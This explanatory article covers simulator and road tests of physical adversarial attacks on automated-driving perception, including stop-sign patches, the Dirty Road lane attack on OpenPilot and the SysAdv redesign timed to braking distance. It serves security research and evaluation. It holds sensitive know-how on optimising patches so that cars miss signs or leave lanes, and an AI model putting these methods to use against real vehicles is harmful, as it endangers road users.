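# What simulator attack tests show about the vulnerability and robustness of automated driving

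## What happens when a physical attack is tested in a driving simulator?

An automated driving system uses sensor data to control some or all of a vehicle's steering, acceleration and braking. Most such systems work in stages. Perception software finds the road, signs and other traffic in camera images and in readings from radar or LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Localisation software estimates where the vehicle is, planning software chooses a manoeuvre, and control software converts that choice into steering and braking commands. Perception relies heavily on machine-learning models, and people can design inputs that make such models err. A *physical adversarial attack* does this by changing the real scene or what a sensor receives. The standard example is a stop sign with an *adversarial patch*, a printed pattern optimised to make a vision model miss or misread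 the sign.

Researchers have published attacks of this kind on driving systems since about 2017. In their survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 48 papers with new attacks on the AI components of these systems. About half of the attacks altered the surface of an object, such as a sign, road, car or shirt.

Each attack has a *threat model*, which states what the attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to change. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on three publicly available driving programs in a simulator, using a typical threat model. The attacker wants the car to stop or leave its lane, and has the internal parameters of the vision model but no access to the rest of the software. The attacker can print one patch and fix it to a road, sign or building,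 but cannot alter it afterward or change the car's GPS and LiDAR readings. In two thirds of the attacks surveyed by Shen and colleagues, the attacker has even more information, with complete knowledge of the system.

### One stop sign, from pattern to score

The search for a pattern begins with ordinary pictures of the place where the patch will go. Wong and colleagues drove the target program past the spot several times in the simulator, saved the camera frames, and calculated from the camera's position and lens where the corners of the patch would fall in each frame. A computer then looks for the one pattern that does the most damage across all the frames. In its common form the problem is

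$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L(f(t(x,p)))\big]$$

where $x$ is a frame, $p$ the pattern, $f$ the detector, and $L$ a number that falls as the detector's confidence in the stop sign falls. The letter $t$ stands for a random change of size, angle, brightness or noise. Averaging over many such changes goes by the name Expectation over Transformation. The hope, as Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, explain it, is that a pattern which survives the random changes will also survive the unknown distortions of a real printer and camera. Wong and colleagues also penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels.

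Researchers then place the pattern in a virtual street. Much of this research uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving with its own towns, weather and traffic. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) added a blank canvas to the scene that could display any image file while the simulation ran, because an early version of CARLA let users place only objects from its built-in library. Wong and colleagues insert the patch into the running scene as a texture, the image that covers a virtual surface. A virtual camera on the car renders the scene from its current position, and the detector processes the rendered image as it would a photograph. It outputs a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score.

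In the simplest tests, braking depends directly on the detector's confidence. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a car in the CARLA simulator accelerated to 85 km/h and braked once the detector's confidence in a stop sign passed a threshold. It stopped at the clean sign and drove past the attacked one.

More complete systems run more software between detecting an object and braking. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) used a tracker, followed by a planner and a controller. The tracker links detections from successive frames into one object, so it can keep track of a sign even if the detector misses it in some frames. The planner came from Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and the controller was of the kind used in production driver-assistance software.

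Scoring comes last, and here a good deal depends on definitions. The *attack success rate* is the share of frames or trials in which the attack causes the intended error. Many papers count the frames in which the detector misses the sign. Wang and colleagues did so for a printed sign that carried a known attack pattern; they filmed it from the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4 and ran the film through YOLO v2, a common detector. The attack scored 71.2 per cent. But YOLO v2 never found the clean sign either beyond 25 metres, and if one applies the same count to their figures for the clean sign, it "succeeds" 66.4 per cent of the time. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, avoid this by measuring against the clean baseline:

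$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{attack}}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $M$ is a measure of detection performance. Applied to the detection rates of Wang and colleagues, this formula gives the same attack about 14 per cent. An attack success rate with no clean baseline beside it is close to uninterpretable.

Other scores measure how the car behaves. In their own stop-sign tests, Shen and colleagues recorded how often the car stopped, how often it crossed the stop line, and how many metres past it the car went. They ran each attack at five speeds, in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather, for a total of 45 combinations.

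### Where the tests differ

The results of a simulator test can depend on whether the patch is part of the simulated scene or pasted onto the rendered images. CARLA and similar simulators do not support adjusting textures by gradient, according to *UNDREAM* (2025), so attack studies typically paste the pattern on after rendering. A pasted patch has no shadow or glare unless someone adds it, so it can cause errors that a real patch would not.

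The experiments of Wong and colleagues fall somewhere in between. Simulated daylight in CARLA bleached the colours of their patches. They tried to model this effect, gave up, and switched off the lighting on the patch so that it kept its own colours regardless of the simulated sunlight. Small colour mismatches still decided the outcome. Against one of the driving programs, a patch optimised with random variation in colour and brightness stopped the car in all three trials, while a patch optimised without that variation had no effect.

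A related difference is how the computer searches for an effective pattern. To improve a pattern efficiently, it needs the gradient, meaning how the detector's error would change with a small change in each pixel of the pattern. Calculating this requires gradients from both the detector and the renderer, and Unreal Engine, the game engine under CARLA, cannot provide them. One workaround is to train a neural network to imitate the renderer, run the search on the imitation, and test the finished pattern in CARLA. Xu and colleagues instead use the real engine to produce the image and measure the error, then use a simpler renderer that has gradients to estimate how to change the pattern. In CARLA, this cut a detector's average precision (a standard accuracy score) from 43.29 per cent to zero with patches that could be as visible as needed, and to 4.22 per cent with changes too faint for a person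 to notice. *ALLUDE* (2026), a newer tool, pairs Mitsuba 3, a renderer that has gradients, with the current version of Unreal Engine. The pairing matters because a pattern tuned in one renderer may do badly in another, and a weak attack result then reflects the mismatch as much as the detector's robustness.

Tests also differ in whether the car's behaviour affects what its camera records next. Many studies run the attack on a fixed set of frames. The model may output a hard left turn in frame 10, but frame 11 still comes from a car that went straight. In a *closed-loop test*, the vehicle's actions change what its sensors see next, so an error can compound, or the car can recover once the patch slides out of view. Wang and colleagues measured detection rates from film of the printed sign, then randomly deleted detections in the simulator at the matching rate for each distance. The car drove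 in a closed loop, but the simulator never rendered the attack in the camera images.

Finally, tests differ in what they measure. *Component-level* evaluation judges an attack by the error of one model, such as the detector, and *system-level* evaluation judges it by what the whole vehicle then does. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a study of pedestrians in patterned T-shirts, does both. The researchers first scored the detector while ignoring steering and brakes, then checked whether its mistake made the car malfunction. System-level tests used to be uncommon. Shen and colleagues surveyed papers on attacks and defences up to 2021 and found that 25.4 per cent included any system-level test. For camera-based object detection, the figure was 7.4 per cent.

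Studies can combine these choices freely. For example, Lian and colleagues render every attack as part of the CARLA scene, which is the more realistic option, but score detectors on separate images with no driving.

### Why researchers use simulators, and why some have declined

Researchers test attacks in simulators partly because road tests are expensive. Shen and colleagues put a research vehicle at about $250,000, before the cost of a test site and the engineers' time. Danger is a harder problem, since most of these attacks aim to make a car do something unsafe. Safety testing in general also requires a lot of driving. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable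 to that of human drivers, and a change to the software can require new evidence. Simulated tests can run in parallel and stage rare, hazardous situations on demand.

Repeatability may be an important advantage of simulators for attack research. Lian and colleagues point out that nobody can photograph two versions of a sign outdoors in exactly the same light from exactly the same angle, and that shadows and viewpoint strongly affect whether a model makes mistakes. In the CARLA simulator, they could keep lighting and viewpoint fixed while comparing 23 attacks against 48 detectors. Simulation can also speed up the design of attacks. Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Talk Proposal*, had made adversarial stop signs and T-shirts by repeatedly designing, printing and testing patterns, and they turned to CARLA to shorten that cycle. When they put a T-shirt pattern that had worked on a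 real person onto a CARLA pedestrian, it still fooled the detector, but only from a limited set of camera positions.

That shrinkage is a small example of the *reality gap*, the difference between the results of a simulated test and those of the corresponding real one. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways this gap can mislead engineers. If driving is easier in the simulator than in the real world, the simulator hides real failures and creates false confidence. A simulator can also produce failures that would never happen on a road, so engineers spend time on a *simulator artefact*.

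In *PhysGAN*, Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019) designed a roadside advertising sign to mislead a model that steers from camera images. They chose not to test it in a simulator because, they wrote, virtual simulators normally cause "sim-to-real transfer issues", so the results would not reflect what happens in the physical world. Instead, they had a person drive a real car at 5 mph. Each second of driving stood for one frame, and the driver turned the wheel by roughly the error that the steering model made on that frame. The car reached the kerb after ten seconds with the adversarial sign in place, but never reached it with the ordinary sign. The road, the light and the printed sign were real, but a person replaced the steering system, and the car moved at a quarter of the 20 mph at which the team had filmed its other road tests. I think this test is also an approximation of automated driving,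 and it isn't obviously a closer one than a simulator would give.

To justify using a simulator, Shen and colleagues drove past a printed adversarial stop sign 20 times, built a similar road in their simulator, and compared the detector's results. The average correlation was 0.75, which they judge sufficient for this kind of security test. The figure covers one attack on one type of sign, and simulated and real results can be correlated even if their levels are quite different.

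### An attack found, or none

A test campaign ends in one of two ways. Either the search produces a pattern that makes the system fail, or the researchers stop without one, which is a *null result*. People cite the first outcome as evidence that a system is vulnerable and the second as evidence that it is robust, and the two claims have different logical forms. Let $A$ be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. "Some attack works" is an existence claim:

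$$\exists\, a \in A : a \text{ succeeds}$$

One example proves it, however the researchers came by that example and however many other patterns failed first. "No attack works" is a universal claim:

$$\forall\, a \in A : a \text{ fails}$$

A claim of robustness covers every attack in the set $A$, including those that nobody has tried. For a patch of only 100 by 100 pixels, with the usual 256 levels for each of three colours, the number of possible patterns has more than 72,000 digits, even with the patch's position fixed. Gradient-based search does far better than guessing, but it still tests only a tiny part of the set. A claim about real cars, whether of robustness or vulnerability, also depends on the simulator results carrying over to the road.

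Shen and colleagues recall a 2017 paper which argued that adversarial examples were not a concern for the object detectors of automated vehicles. Two papers in 2018 refuted this general claim by presenting working physical attacks on camera-based detectors.

A claim about all possible attacks can be supported, but it needs a different kind of evidence. One of the programs that Wong and colleagues attacked, TCP, ignores the path from its vision model when that path points too far from the next GPS waypoint. By analysing the routes, they found that this rule alone makes steering attacks impossible at at least 30 per cent of the locations in one CARLA town. This result follows from the rule itself, so it holds for any patch pattern, which a search for patches could not have shown. It holds only within their threat model, in which the attacker cannot tamper with the GPS.

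## What does an attack that works in the simulator establish?

One working attack proves that a system is vulnerable, but an attack that has worked only in a simulator proves this only for the simulated system. If a detector tested in CARLA misses a stop sign with an adversarial patch on it, the test shows that a particular model makes an error on a particular set of rendered images. Anyone with the same files can rerun the test to check this result. Whether a real car would miss a real sign depends on further facts, most of which lie outside the simulator.

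### From a rendered image to a real car

Let $p$ be the attack pattern and $s$ the situation in which the car meets it, including the place, the light and the car's path. The renderer turns these into an image $R(s,p)$, and the model $f$ processes that image. A successful test shows that

$$f(R(s,p)) \text{ is wrong}$$

in the situations tested. The claim that people usually want to make concerns a physical object $p^*$, a real situation $s^*$, a real camera $C$ and the model $f^*$ installed in the car:

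$$f^*(C(s^*,p^*)) \text{ is wrong, and the vehicle fails as a result.}$$

Getting from one statement to the other takes four premises:

1. Someone can make the object and put it in place. A printer has to reproduce the colours, and the attacker has to install the patch without anybody stopping them or removing it.
2. The real sensor would record what the simulator rendered. The match need not be perfect, but the differences have to be too small to undo the error.
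3. The tested model is the one in the car. This covers the software version, and also any cropping or other processing of the image before the model receives it.
4. The rest of the vehicle does not absorb the error. Other software, other sensors or a human driver may keep the car safe even though one model is wrong.

If any of these premises is false, the simulated attack does not show that the real car is vulnerable. The car may still be vulnerable to a different attack, so a false premise is not evidence that the car is safe either.

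A simulator that is accurate enough for ordinary driving can still be wrong for an optimised patch, so realistic images are not enough to support the premise about the sensor. The search keeps any change to the pattern that increases the model's error on rendered images, whether the change exploits a weakness in the model or a quirk of the renderer. If the renderer drew fine stripes slightly too sharply, nobody would notice on a wall or a hedge, but a search that runs for thousands of steps may well settle on fine stripes. Random changes of size, angle and brightness during the search make this less likely, but only for the kinds of variation that the researchers included.

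Researchers can check the premises one at a time, often without staging a full attack on a moving car. Printing and photographing a patch costs little, and testing the vehicle's response requires a car and an empty road but not necessarily a patch.

### The Dirty Road attack

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, tested an attack on lane centering in this piecemeal way. Lane centering is a driver-assistance function in which a camera finds the lane lines and software steers the car along the middle of the lane while the human driver keeps watching. The target was OpenPilot, open-source software that owners could at the time install in more than 80 car models by mounting a dashcam.

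The attack is a long road patch that looks like a repaired strip of asphalt, with pale grey stains that are always dimmer than lane paint. Wherever the patch covers a lane line, the team redrew the line on top. A driver can still see where the lane goes, but the model's estimate of the lane bends to one side. To succeed, the patch had to shift the car sideways by 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road, which is enough to leave the lane. It had to do so within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a road hazard.

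OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can change, so fooling the model for one frame moves a car travelling at 45 mph by at most 0.3 millimetres. The patch therefore has to work over many consecutive frames, and what the camera records in each frame depends on how far the car has already drifted. Sato and colleagues used a simple mathematical model of the car's motion to calculate where the attacked car would be in the next frame, then warped the image from a recorded drive along the road to match.

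The tests used 80 scenarios built from 40 clips of real driving. The patches succeeded in at least 97.5 per cent of them, taking about 0.9 seconds on average. With patches only 12 metres long, the method that calculated the drift succeeded in 66 per cent of scenarios, while a version that optimised the patch for single frames succeeded in none.

The team then put a patch into LGSVL, a driving simulator from the electronics company LG, on two virtual roads. One road had a concrete barrier on the left and the other had an oncoming truck. The car started from 18 positions, nine across the lane at each of two distances from the patch, and the team ran each start ten times on each road. The car hit the barrier or the truck in all 360 runs.

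The attack succeeded in all 360 runs, but most of the runs repeat the same evidence. They vary the car's starting point, which shows that the attack works from different approaches, but they all use the same renderer and software version. Any error in how the simulator rendered stained asphalt would have affected every run. The simulated patch was also 70 metres long, about twice the length of the longest patch in the tests on recorded driving, and the team had adjusted its colours to suit the simulator.

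To test the premise about the sensor, the team built a 1:12 model road from printed paper, laid a printed patch on it, and filmed it with OpenPilot's own camera device on a tripod. They had calculated that the software would steer 23.4 degrees to the left, and it steered 24.5 degrees to the left. Without the patch, it steered 0.9 degrees to the right. The angle stayed between 20 and 24 degrees under 12 light levels, and the attack also worked from 45 camera positions. This is good evidence that the attack still works when the patch is printed and filmed. However, the test did not cover a moving camera or direct sun, since the brightest light matched an overcast midday.

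The team also tested whether the attack depended on one exact model, using three versions of OpenPilot whose lane-detection models differed a good deal. Patches succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time against the version they were designed for, and 63 per cent of the time on average against another version. The models evidently share a weakness, but a software update between the test and the drive could make about a third of the successful attacks fail. The team acknowledges that it does not know whether other manufacturers' systems share the weakness, because OpenPilot was the only production system with public code.

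To test the vehicle's response, the team used a Toyota Camry at 28 mph on a dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten normal ones. Its automatic emergency braking never engaged. The collision warning sounded in five of the runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, far too late for a driver to respond. However, the team put no patch on the road and instead fed OpenPilot false lane readings from the simulated attack, so the error did not come from the real camera.

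No experiment put a printed patch in front of a moving car. OpenPilot would not engage in the Camry below 28 mph, the team had no private test site, and they could not lay such a patch on a public road. Their case therefore combines several partial tests that leave gaps between them. The printed patch represented one 12 metres long, while the simulated one was 70 metres long. The Camry test assumes that a real camera passing over a real patch would produce errors like the simulated ones. It is still reasonable to conclude that OpenPilot was vulnerable at the time. The paper road test is probably stronger evidence for this than the 360 simulated crashes, because it tested the premise that a simulator is least able to support.

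### How simulators produce false successes

Some attacks that succeed in simulation rely on a patch that nobody could print, and in other cases the patch is not what causes the success. Experiments with *ALLUDE*, a tool that pairs Unreal Engine with a differentiable renderer, include examples of both.

Careless pasting is one cause. Studies that add the pattern after rendering often mark its place with a plain coloured area, like a green screen, and a program then finds the corners of that area in each image. If the program is off by a couple of pixels, the pattern looks different from one frame to the next. A printed patch would not change this way, so the test measures an attack that could not exist. ALLUDE concludes that pasting makes attacks look stronger, and defences weaker, than they are. It illustrates this problem but does not measure it, and the jitter might instead weaken an attack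 that needs exact placement.

Another cause is a detector that misses the object even without an attack. The researchers drew a balanced sample of 100 test configurations from 5,400 possible combinations of object, weather, camera path, search method and detector. In 14 of the 100, the detector did not find the object even with its ordinary appearance. They dropped those 14, and the attack succeeded in 40 of the remaining 86, or 46.5 per cent. Counting every undetected object as a success would have given 54 out of 100. The patch did not cause the 14 excluded misses. Some may be realistic, since heavy fog hides real objects too, and others may come from a poorly rendered scene.

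Rendering can also distort comparisons between objects. In the same sample, the attack hid the traffic light in all eight configurations and the fire hydrant in none of ten. The researchers attribute part of this difference to shape, since detectors recognise a hydrant mostly from its outline, which a surface pattern cannot change. But Unreal Engine also applies textures differently to different 3D models, so the same permitted change to the pattern had a stronger visible effect on some objects than on others. A ranking of real objects by vulnerability based on these results would therefore partly reflect differences between the 3D models.

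The ALLUDE researchers also re-tested three published car camouflages, CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA, which are full-body paint patterns meant to hide a car from a detector. They applied each one to a virtual Audi and ran the DETR detector on the images, first with a fixed camera under nine kinds of weather and light, then along four other camera paths at clear noon. The score below is average precision, where 1 means the detector finds the car reliably and 0 means the car is hidden. The averages come from the individual scores the researchers published.

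| Pattern on the car | Clear noon, fixed camera | Night, fixed camera | Average of nine weather conditions, fixed camera | Average of four other camera paths, clear noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

From one viewpoint, RAUCA hid the car completely in all nine weather conditions. When the viewpoint changed, the detector recovered much of its accuracy, with scores from 0.20 for a fixed frontal camera to 0.59 for a camera circling close to the car, though the car was still harder to find than with ordinary paint. The researchers' own pattern, optimised for DETR itself, did worse, with the detector's score rising from 0.00 in every kind of weather to an average of 0.71 on the other camera paths.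 A passing driver sees a parked car from a continuously changing angle, so nine successes from one viewpoint are weaker evidence about the road than they seem.

CAMOU and FCA had no effect at clear noon from the fixed camera, but both hid the car at dusk, at night and in heavy rain. Random noise also hid the car completely at night, so the night-time scores aren't good evidence that the two designs work. Averaged over the nine conditions, noise did slightly better than CAMOU, so CAMOU's careful optimisation doesn't explain the results in the dark scenes. They might come from a real weakness of DETR for unusual surfaces in poor light, or from how the engine renders such surfaces. ALLUDE includes no physical tests that could decide between the two.

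A change of detector also makes these figures harder to interpret. CAMOU was optimised against Mask R-CNN, and FCA and RAUCA used YOLOv3. The figures here are for DETR, which works differently from both. CAMOU and FCA may therefore have failed at clear noon because the detector changed, which would be an example of the third premise failing.

### Simulated results beside real ones

Simulator experiments can show that an attack works only under narrow conditions, but only a physical test can show that it doesn't work outside the simulator. Few studies have run the same attack in both settings.

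Shen and colleagues compared a simulated stop-sign test with real drives. They drove towards a printed sign at 10 mph from 300 feet away, filming through the windscreen with a phone. For each of the 20 real drives, they correlated the detector's confidence over time with its confidence in a single simulated drive. The correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, with an average of 0.75.

These figures do not show that the levels matched, because shifting or stretching a trace leaves Pearson's correlation $r$ unchanged. For any two traces $x$ and $y$, and any numbers $a$ and $b$ with $b$ above zero,

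$$r(x,\, a + b\,y) = r(x, y).$$

If the detector's confidence rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during the simulated drive and was always twice as high during the real one, rising from 0.10 to 0.50, the correlation would be 1. But the team's detector reported a sign only when its confidence reached 0.3, so it would detect the sign only in the real drive. In both drives, the sign also grows larger in the picture as the car approaches, which could produce a respectable correlation even if the pattern behaved quite differently in the two settings. Correlating the simulated trace with one from a real drive past an unaltered sign would help check for this.

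The same team also compared levels, which gives better evidence. They rebuilt the ShapeShifter attack from its public code and tested it in the simulator at the 15 combinations of distance and angle that its designers had used. It succeeded at 12 of them, compared with the 11 its designers had reported. The team did the same for the RP2 attack, which made the detector fail in 66.4 per cent of simulated frames, close to the 63.5 per cent its designers had reported outdoors. Both simulated figures are slightly higher than the published ones. The team could not reproduce the published strength of a third attack, which had no public code.

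A close match in overall success rate can hide a large error in some conditions. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) photographed real places from many angles and reconstructed each one as a 3D scene using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs. They embedded an attack patch in the reconstruction and rendered it from new positions. To check the method, they photographed physical patches in seven real scenes. The attack success rate in the reconstructions was 99.30 per cent consistent with the rate in the photographs. Image-plane transformation, the common method of rotating, scaling and warping a pattern and then pasting it into a picture, was 93.54 per cent consistent.

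The simpler method's figure is fairly good, but its errors were uneven. In close views from a steep angle, it could predict a high success rate where the physical patch almost never worked. This happens because pasting treats the patch as a flat overlay, which can keep its front-facing appearance when a real patch would be foreshortened, partly hidden or too small to have an effect. These errors matter on the road because a car sees a kerbside sign close up and at an angle just before passing it.

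Yuan and Zhang suggest describing an attack by its *operational envelope*, the set of viewing conditions in which it succeeds:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta : S(\theta) = 1\}$$

$\theta$ is one combination of distance, angle and camera settings, $\Theta$ is the set of all combinations considered, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds there and 0 otherwise. This helps separate two claims that a single success rate does not distinguish. One condition in the envelope is enough to show that some attack works, but to show a threat to traffic, the envelope must cover enough of a car's approach to affect its driving. The two researchers mapped existing attacks in 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 street scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo, and found that patches often failed outside a narrow range around the view they were made for.

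AdvScene handles only flat, printed patches in mostly static scenes, and it needs many photographs of the actual place. It shows that a simulation based on a particular real place can be accurate, but it doesn't show how accurate a generic virtual town is.

### Can simulation replace physical tests of attacks?

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared whole drives on a physical track and in a simulator. They used one-sixteenth-scale electric cars on an 11-metre indoor track and rebuilt the track in the simulator from a high-resolution photograph. They matched the virtual camera to the real one in lens, height and frame rate. Three published steering models, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, drove in both settings. They trained each model separately for the two settings, on 30 laps of human driving in each. All three models could complete 50 laps without leaving the track.

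The researchers then disturbed the camera images during 321 matched pairs of laps, each with one simulated lap and one real lap. In 285 pairs the disturbance was an ordinary corruption such as blur, noise or artificial fog. In the other 36 it was adversarial, a fixed pattern that the software added to camera frames to push the steering to one side. They scored each lap from 0, for no failure, to 15, for a car that left the track at the start and could not return.

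Under ordinary corruptions, the car usually scored worse on the real track than in the simulator when the two scores differed. The scores were equal in 165 pairs, worse on the real track in 76 and worse in the simulator in 44. The number of laps with some failure was almost the same, at 206 real and 197 simulated. The failures differed more in severity, with the real car leaving the track permanently in 191 laps and the simulated car in 152.

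Attacks showed the opposite pattern. Scores were equal in 20 of the 36 pairs and worse in the simulator in the other 16. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images are more varied and noisy, which disrupts the adversarial pattern, while clean rendered images are more predictable and so easier to attack. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of these image differences.

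From this they infer that developers can reliably test for adversarial attacks "in simulation platforms only", but the data do not support this well. If reality were never worse than the simulator, the simulator would give an upper limit on the harm an attack can do, and a car that passed the simulated test would also pass the real one. This would be valuable because a failed attack in the simulator would then count as evidence of safety on the road.

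Failure in the simulator did not reliably predict failure on the real track. The attack caused a failure in 32 of the 36 simulated laps but in only 22 of the real laps. Chauffeur failed eight times in the simulator and never in reality. No real lap was worse than the simulated lap it was paired with, so all 22 real failures also occurred in the simulator. The other ten simulated failures, nearly a third, did not occur on the track. The researchers note that simulated attacks tend to overestimate the number of failures.

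A simulated pass is the more important case for their inference, but there is very little evidence on it. The car completed the attacked lap without failure in only four simulated runs, all with Chauffeur, and the real car also completed all four. If the four are independent, finding no exceptions is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true exception rate as high as 53 per cent. The figure of zero out of 36 is weaker evidence than it looks, because 12 of those pairs belong to DAVE-2, which got the maximum score of 15 in every simulated lap, so the real car could not have scored worse.

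The attack was also digital in both settings. Software added the pattern to the image after the camera had taken it, so nobody had to print anything, and light and viewing angle could not affect it. The experiment therefore barely tests the premises about making the object and recording it with a real sensor. The method computes a pattern from the training images of the model under attack, and each setting had its own trained models, so the patterns used on the real car seem to have been computed for it rather than carried over from the simulator. The researchers found that one attack method did less harm on the real car than in the simulator. That helps in judging how far to trust a simulated success, but it does not show whether a particular simulated attack would work in the real world.

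An attack can also be weaker in the simulator than in the real world. The T-shirt pattern of Cornelius and colleagues lost strength when they moved it from a real person into CARLA, so a team that had started in the simulator might have underestimated its strength. The results for ordinary corruptions also support this. Stocco and colleagues suggest that their simulator may ignore real-world details that matter for exposing failures, and an attacker can look for those details.

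The inference has a more basic problem that a larger sample would not fix. All 36 pairs began with an attack that could run in both settings, so the comparison could not include attacks that rely on a physical effect missing from the simulator.

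## Does a fooled detector mean that the vehicle will fail?

A car's cameras capture a stop sign in dozens of frames as it approaches, and the car can stop in time even if the detector misses the sign in most of them. A fooled detector causes a failure only if the errors occur when the vehicle needs a correct detection and nothing else in the vehicle corrects for them. A closed-loop simulator can test this because it runs the tracker, planner and controller together and records whether the car stops.

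### Why the car still stopped

Shen and colleagues ran three known stop-sign attacks, ShapeShifter, RP2 and SIB ("Seeing Isn't Believing"), through their 45 combinations of speed, light and weather. Against the detector alone, the attacks were strong. ShapeShifter, for example, hid the sign in more than 90 per cent of frames within 10 metres. But RP2 and SIB never made the car cross the stop line, and ShapeShifter did so only at 10 mph, the lowest speed tested. The tracker had already registered the sign from further away and kept it on its list while the detector was missing the sign. At 10 mph the car spends longer close to the sign, so the detector missed it in enough consecutive frames for the tracker to drop it.

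Wang and colleagues got a similar result using detection rates measured from printed signs on a real road. They tested five combinations of attack and detector. Component-level success ranged from 5.2 per cent, for SIB against Faster R-CNN, to 71.2 per cent, for RP2 against YOLO v2. In the closed-loop simulation, the car approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs for each case. They report no run in which an attack made the car cross the line.

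The explanation lies in where the car has to start braking. A car travelling at speed $v$ that slows at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. Wang and colleagues give about 15 metres at 30 mph and about 20 metres at 35 mph, which corresponds to hard braking at 6 m/s². The same rate gives about 10 metres at 25 mph. If the tracker has the sign on its list when the car reaches that point, the car brakes.

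It is difficult to remove a sign from the tracker's list of objects. With the settings used in Apollo, the tracker adds an object after four consecutive detections and deletes it after six consecutive misses. Against SIB, YOLO v3 found the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph must brake. At 20 frames a second, the car covers those five metres in about seven frames. If misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in six given frames is $0.096^6$, less than one in a million.

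RP2, the attack with the highest score, had even less effect between 10 and 20 metres, where a car at these speeds has to decide to stop. Between 10 and 15 metres, YOLO v2 found the attacked sign in 76.2 per cent of frames and the clean sign in 71.3 per cent. Between 15 and 20 metres, the figures were 34.6 and 31.3 per cent, so the attacked sign was, if anything, slightly easier to detect. The pattern reduced detection only within 10 metres, too late to matter for a car already braking.

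### An attack designed around the braking point

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to fit how a car approaches a sign. Their method, SysAdv, changes the search for a pattern in two ways, both involving the sizes at which the sign appears in the training images.

Earlier attacks sampled these sizes uniformly. A car driving at a steady speed sees something quite different, because a distant sign hardly grows from one frame to the next while a close one grows quickly. If $L$ is the real width of the sign, $f$ the focal length of the camera and $D$ the distance, the sign's width in the image is $s = Lf/D$. For a camera taking $\eta$ frames a second, the number of frames $F$ in which the sign appears at around size $s$ follows

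$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v s^2}.$$

Frames in which the sign appears small are far more common than frames in which it appears large, and SysAdv samples each sign size $s$ in proportion to $1/s^2$.

The other change limits the range of sign sizes for which SysAdv optimises the pattern. Hiding the sign gains the attacker almost nothing once the car is closer than its braking distance, and beyond a certain distance the detector misses even a clean sign, so SysAdv covers only the distances in between. A narrower range also makes the pattern easier to optimise. In a simulated comparison, RP2 optimised for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide hid the sign in 81.1 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, compared with 1.0 per cent when optimised for 30 to 416 pixels. The wide-range version was clearly better only within 5 metres of the sign, where a car at normal speed could no longer stop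 in time.

The team printed the new patterns, filmed them on the road as before, and fed the detection rates into the same simulation. The table shows the rates for YOLO v5 with FTE ("Fooling the Eyes"), another published attack.

| Distance to the sign | Clean sign detected | Sign with original FTE detected | Sign with redesigned FTE detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |
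| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |

The car's behaviour follows these rates closely. At 35 mph, it must brake by about 20 metres, and by then the detector has hardly ever detected the sign with the redesigned pattern. The car crossed the line in all ten runs. At 30 mph, it must brake by about 15 metres, and by then the detector has found the sign in about half of the most recent frames. The car crossed the line in eight of ten runs. At 25 mph, it must brake by about 10 metres, where the detector detects the sign almost every time, and the redesigned attack never worked. Adding a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels made the pattern more effective at close range, and the car then crossed the line in one of ten runs.

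Across the six combinations of attack and speed that the team counted, the violation rate rose from zero to an average of about 70 per cent. Sampling realistic sizes alone raised it to only 20 per cent, and limiting the range raised it to 28 per cent.

The simulated car was the same in both rounds, so the earlier result of zero applied only to the three published attack methods and did not show that the car was robust. The original papers had optimised their patterns for the detector's average error over a wide range of distances. The first serious search for the pattern that would do most harm to a braking car came later, and it succeeded.

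### What the simulated car took for granted

The original result of zero violations also depends on how the simulated car was set up. Wang and colleagues repeated the FTE test against YOLO v5 at 35 mph with gentler braking of 3.4 m/s². Under the original attack, the car then committed violations in 20 per cent of runs using Apollo's tracker settings and in 50 per cent using those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. The car needs about 36 metres to stop at this rate of braking, and at that distance the detector finds even a clean sign in only about a quarter of frames. Wang and colleagues did not publish clean-sign runs for these settings, so it is hard to say how many of the violations the attack caused.

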